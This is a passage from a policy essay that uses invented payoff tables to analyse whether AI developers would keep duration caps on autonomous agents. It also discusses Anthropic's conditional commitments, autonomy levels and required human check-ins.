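### Waiting for rivals

Anthropic replaced part of its old promise with conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their protections and delay its own work if necessary. If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will follow the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A revision in April 2026 added that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases.

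A and B can move from $70 million each to $90 million each if both promise to cap on the condition that the other does, and both mean it. But if each waits for the other to go first, neither will ever cap, even though both have kept their promises. They could solve this by agreeing on a start date, though each would still need evidence that the other had kept to it.

The evidence is harder to get when there are more competitors. Suppose that a developer has four rivals and will cap only if it has strong evidence that all of them have done so. If the chance of getting that evidence is 80% for each rival, independently, the chance of getting it for all four is

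$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

so the promise would more often than not have no effect, even if every rival were in fact complying. Anthropic itself warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

A duration cap is easier to check than most safety measures. A vendor can buy a competitor's subscription, start an agent and see whether it stops on time. But it can't see a private contract that lifts the cap for a large bank, or the agents that the competitor's own researchers use. Vendors also couldn't fully enforce the cap on their own customers. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into a session, so it couldn't tell the ninth hour of a customer's run from the first. Customers can also download an openly available model and run it without any vendor's limit.

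How much secrecy matters depends on how patient the companies are. Suppose that A quietly lifts its cap, that B finds out after *n* quarters, and that both then abandon their caps for good. Going by the table, A gains at a rate of $15 million a year until B finds out and loses $20 million a year afterwards. If A values each quarter's profit at *δ* times the profit of the quarter before, it does better to keep its promise when

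$$15(1-\delta^n) \le 20\,\delta^n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta^n \ge \tfrac{3}{7}$$

If *δ* is 0.9, A would keep its promise even if cheating took two years to discover, but if *δ* is 0.7, it would do so only if B would find out within six months. Companies that think the next year or two will decide who dominates the market probably have a *δ* closer to 0.7, and a secret exemption for one large customer could easily stay hidden for more than six months.

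Competition can also push standards up. In another of its new commitments, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. A developer that introduced a cap and published good evidence that it prevented serious harm could put some pressure on Anthropic to follow. The pressure would be modest, because the commitment covers only catastrophic risks and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a product to catch up.

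### Caps that cost less to keep

A one-hour cap on every agent is about the most expensive cap anyone would propose. The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. The last column shows how much a developer would gain by dropping its cap. In this example, that gain is the same whether or not the other developer has a cap. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Version | Both cap | Only one caps | Neither caps | Gain from dropping the cap |
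|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour cap on everything | 90 each | 55 with cap, 105 without | 70 each | 15 |
| Sixteen-hour cap on everything | 88 each | 74 with cap, 84 without | 70 each | −4 |
| One-hour cap, with a $20 million insurance penalty for not having one | 90 each | 55 with cap, 85 without | 50 each | −5 |
| One-hour cap on high-risk uses only | 87 each | 76 with cap, 81 without | 70 each | −6 |

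These numbers are invented, so the survival of the last three caps doesn't prove that real caps would survive. The break-even points are more useful because they show what a developer would have to find out.

A sixteen-hour cap lets an agent work from the end of one office day to the start of the next, so customers lose little except weekend runs. Asana, whose staff checked their agents every morning and evening, might never have noticed it. The table is based on the assumption that this cap loses a fifth as much business as a one-hour cap and saves each company $10 million of the $15 million in accident costs. The cap would last as long as it saved each company more than $6 million.

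But a cap that customers don't notice may not do much for safety. A sixteen-hour cap would have made no difference to Asana, because somebody was already checking. The cap only helps with customers who would otherwise leave an agent alone for longer. To decide whether to keep it, a developer would need to know how many accidents begin after the sixteenth hour. If most begin in the first two hours, the cap would be nearly useless, even though it would inconvenience few customers.

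Liability and insurance affect the other side of the inequality. If a court or an insurer made a developer pay more for accidents during unlimited runs, the developer would have a reason to keep its cap even if its competitors had none. In the example, the extra cost would have to exceed $15 million a year. This assumes that the developer pays. If its contracts make customers responsible for what their agents do, customers rather than the developer will want more frequent checks. Requiring a click on "continue" could make matters worse if it mainly shifted the blame to whoever clicked.

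Buyers' own rules have a similar weakness as support for a general cap. A bank might insist that someone inspect each agent every four hours. If enough buyers did the same, a vendor would have a good reason to build a setting for it, but could make the setting optional and keep selling unlimited runs to everyone else. Such rules would protect the bank without solving the dilemma between developers.

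In the last row, the one-hour cap applies only to dangerous work, such as moving money or changing medical records. The assumption is that such work accounts for a tenth of the business that companies would lose under a general cap, and for 60% of the accident costs. The cap would survive if it saved each company more than $3 million. This is the easiest condition to meet, if risk is concentrated in a small share of agents' work.

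Anthropic's study of agent use gives some support to that assumption. The company had Claude rate groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Several of the most autonomous groups were fairly harmless. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and monitoring email and passing on urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier, at 4.4, but scored only 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both scales, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest ones were security tests. The ratings cover single actions, though, so they don't show how long the agents ran.

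They do show how much a cap would depend on who decides what counts as risky. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. A cap that relied on such ratings might exempt an agent that could lose its owner's savings overnight. A developer under commercial pressure could also keep its cap in name but shorten the list of uses it covers, which would attract much less attention than abolishing it.

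### The argument over required check-ins

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) would go much further than a cap. According to the summary in Anthropic's study, they argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all, because the risk grows with the autonomy. A duration cap doesn't fit that view well, because it limits how long an agent works on its own but not what it may decide during that time. An agent running for eight hours could still be fully autonomous. A company that stopped building such agents while its competitors continued would also face the same dilemma as developer A, with far more revenue at stake.

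*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as "a deliberate design decision", separate from how capable the agent is. It describes five levels, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can work at any of them. An engineer who leaves an agent running overnight and goes to bed is at most an observer. With an eight-hour cap, someone would have to act as an approver three times a day.

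This is a good answer to the claim that longer unattended runs follow automatically from better models. But a developer can be free to choose a cap and still face too much pressure to keep it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* identifies one source of that pressure: researchers usually judge agents by how accurately they complete tasks on their own. An agent gets no credit on such a test for stopping to ask a useful question. The essay also proposes "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents behave. A certificate that recorded the longest time an agent could work without approval would give competitors some of the evidence that a conditional promise needs.

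Anthropic says it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns" and would rather ask whether people can step in than make them approve each action. Its argument is against rules imposed from outside, so a developer could accept it and still adopt its own cap. Read literally, though, the objection covers a compulsory check every eight hours, because Anthropic says the focus should not be on "requiring particular forms of involvement" and a scheduled renewal is one such form.

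Anthropic's main complaint about compulsory approvals is friction, which depends on how many approvals are required. In the 24-hour GutCheck trial, approving every tool call would have required a decision every 77 seconds, while an eight-hour cap would have required two decisions before the run ended.

Anthropic's own test may count in favor of a cap. Someone who is asleep or away for the weekend can't intervene unless the agent or a monitoring system can reach them. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often could do so because they were present. A cap that brings a person back every few hours at least lets them intervene for a while.

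An engineer who returns to forty subagents and a long log may be able to stop the run but unable to judge whether it should continue. On its *Trustworthy agents* page, Anthropic acknowledges that subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that is no longer visible as a single series of actions. This problem is a stronger objection to periodic checks than the friction they cause, and a shorter cap would only partly address it. Anthropic recommends that product developers give users a trustworthy view of what agents are doing and a simple way to redirect them, and a cap would be of little use without both.

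The evidence also comes mainly from programming, where an agent's work is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic expects that people in those fields may be slower to stop approving each step. A check every few hours might therefore suit a hospital but be pointless for a programmer fixing a web page.

Anthropic would lose revenue from any rule that left agents idle at night. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and some of its other recommendations go against that financial interest. It urges developers to train models to stop and ask when uncertain, which shortens runs, and to spend money on monitoring. But its interest is a good reason to want direct evidence about periodic checks. The study couldn't provide that evidence because nearly all the turns it measured ended hours before an eight-hour check would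 have been due.
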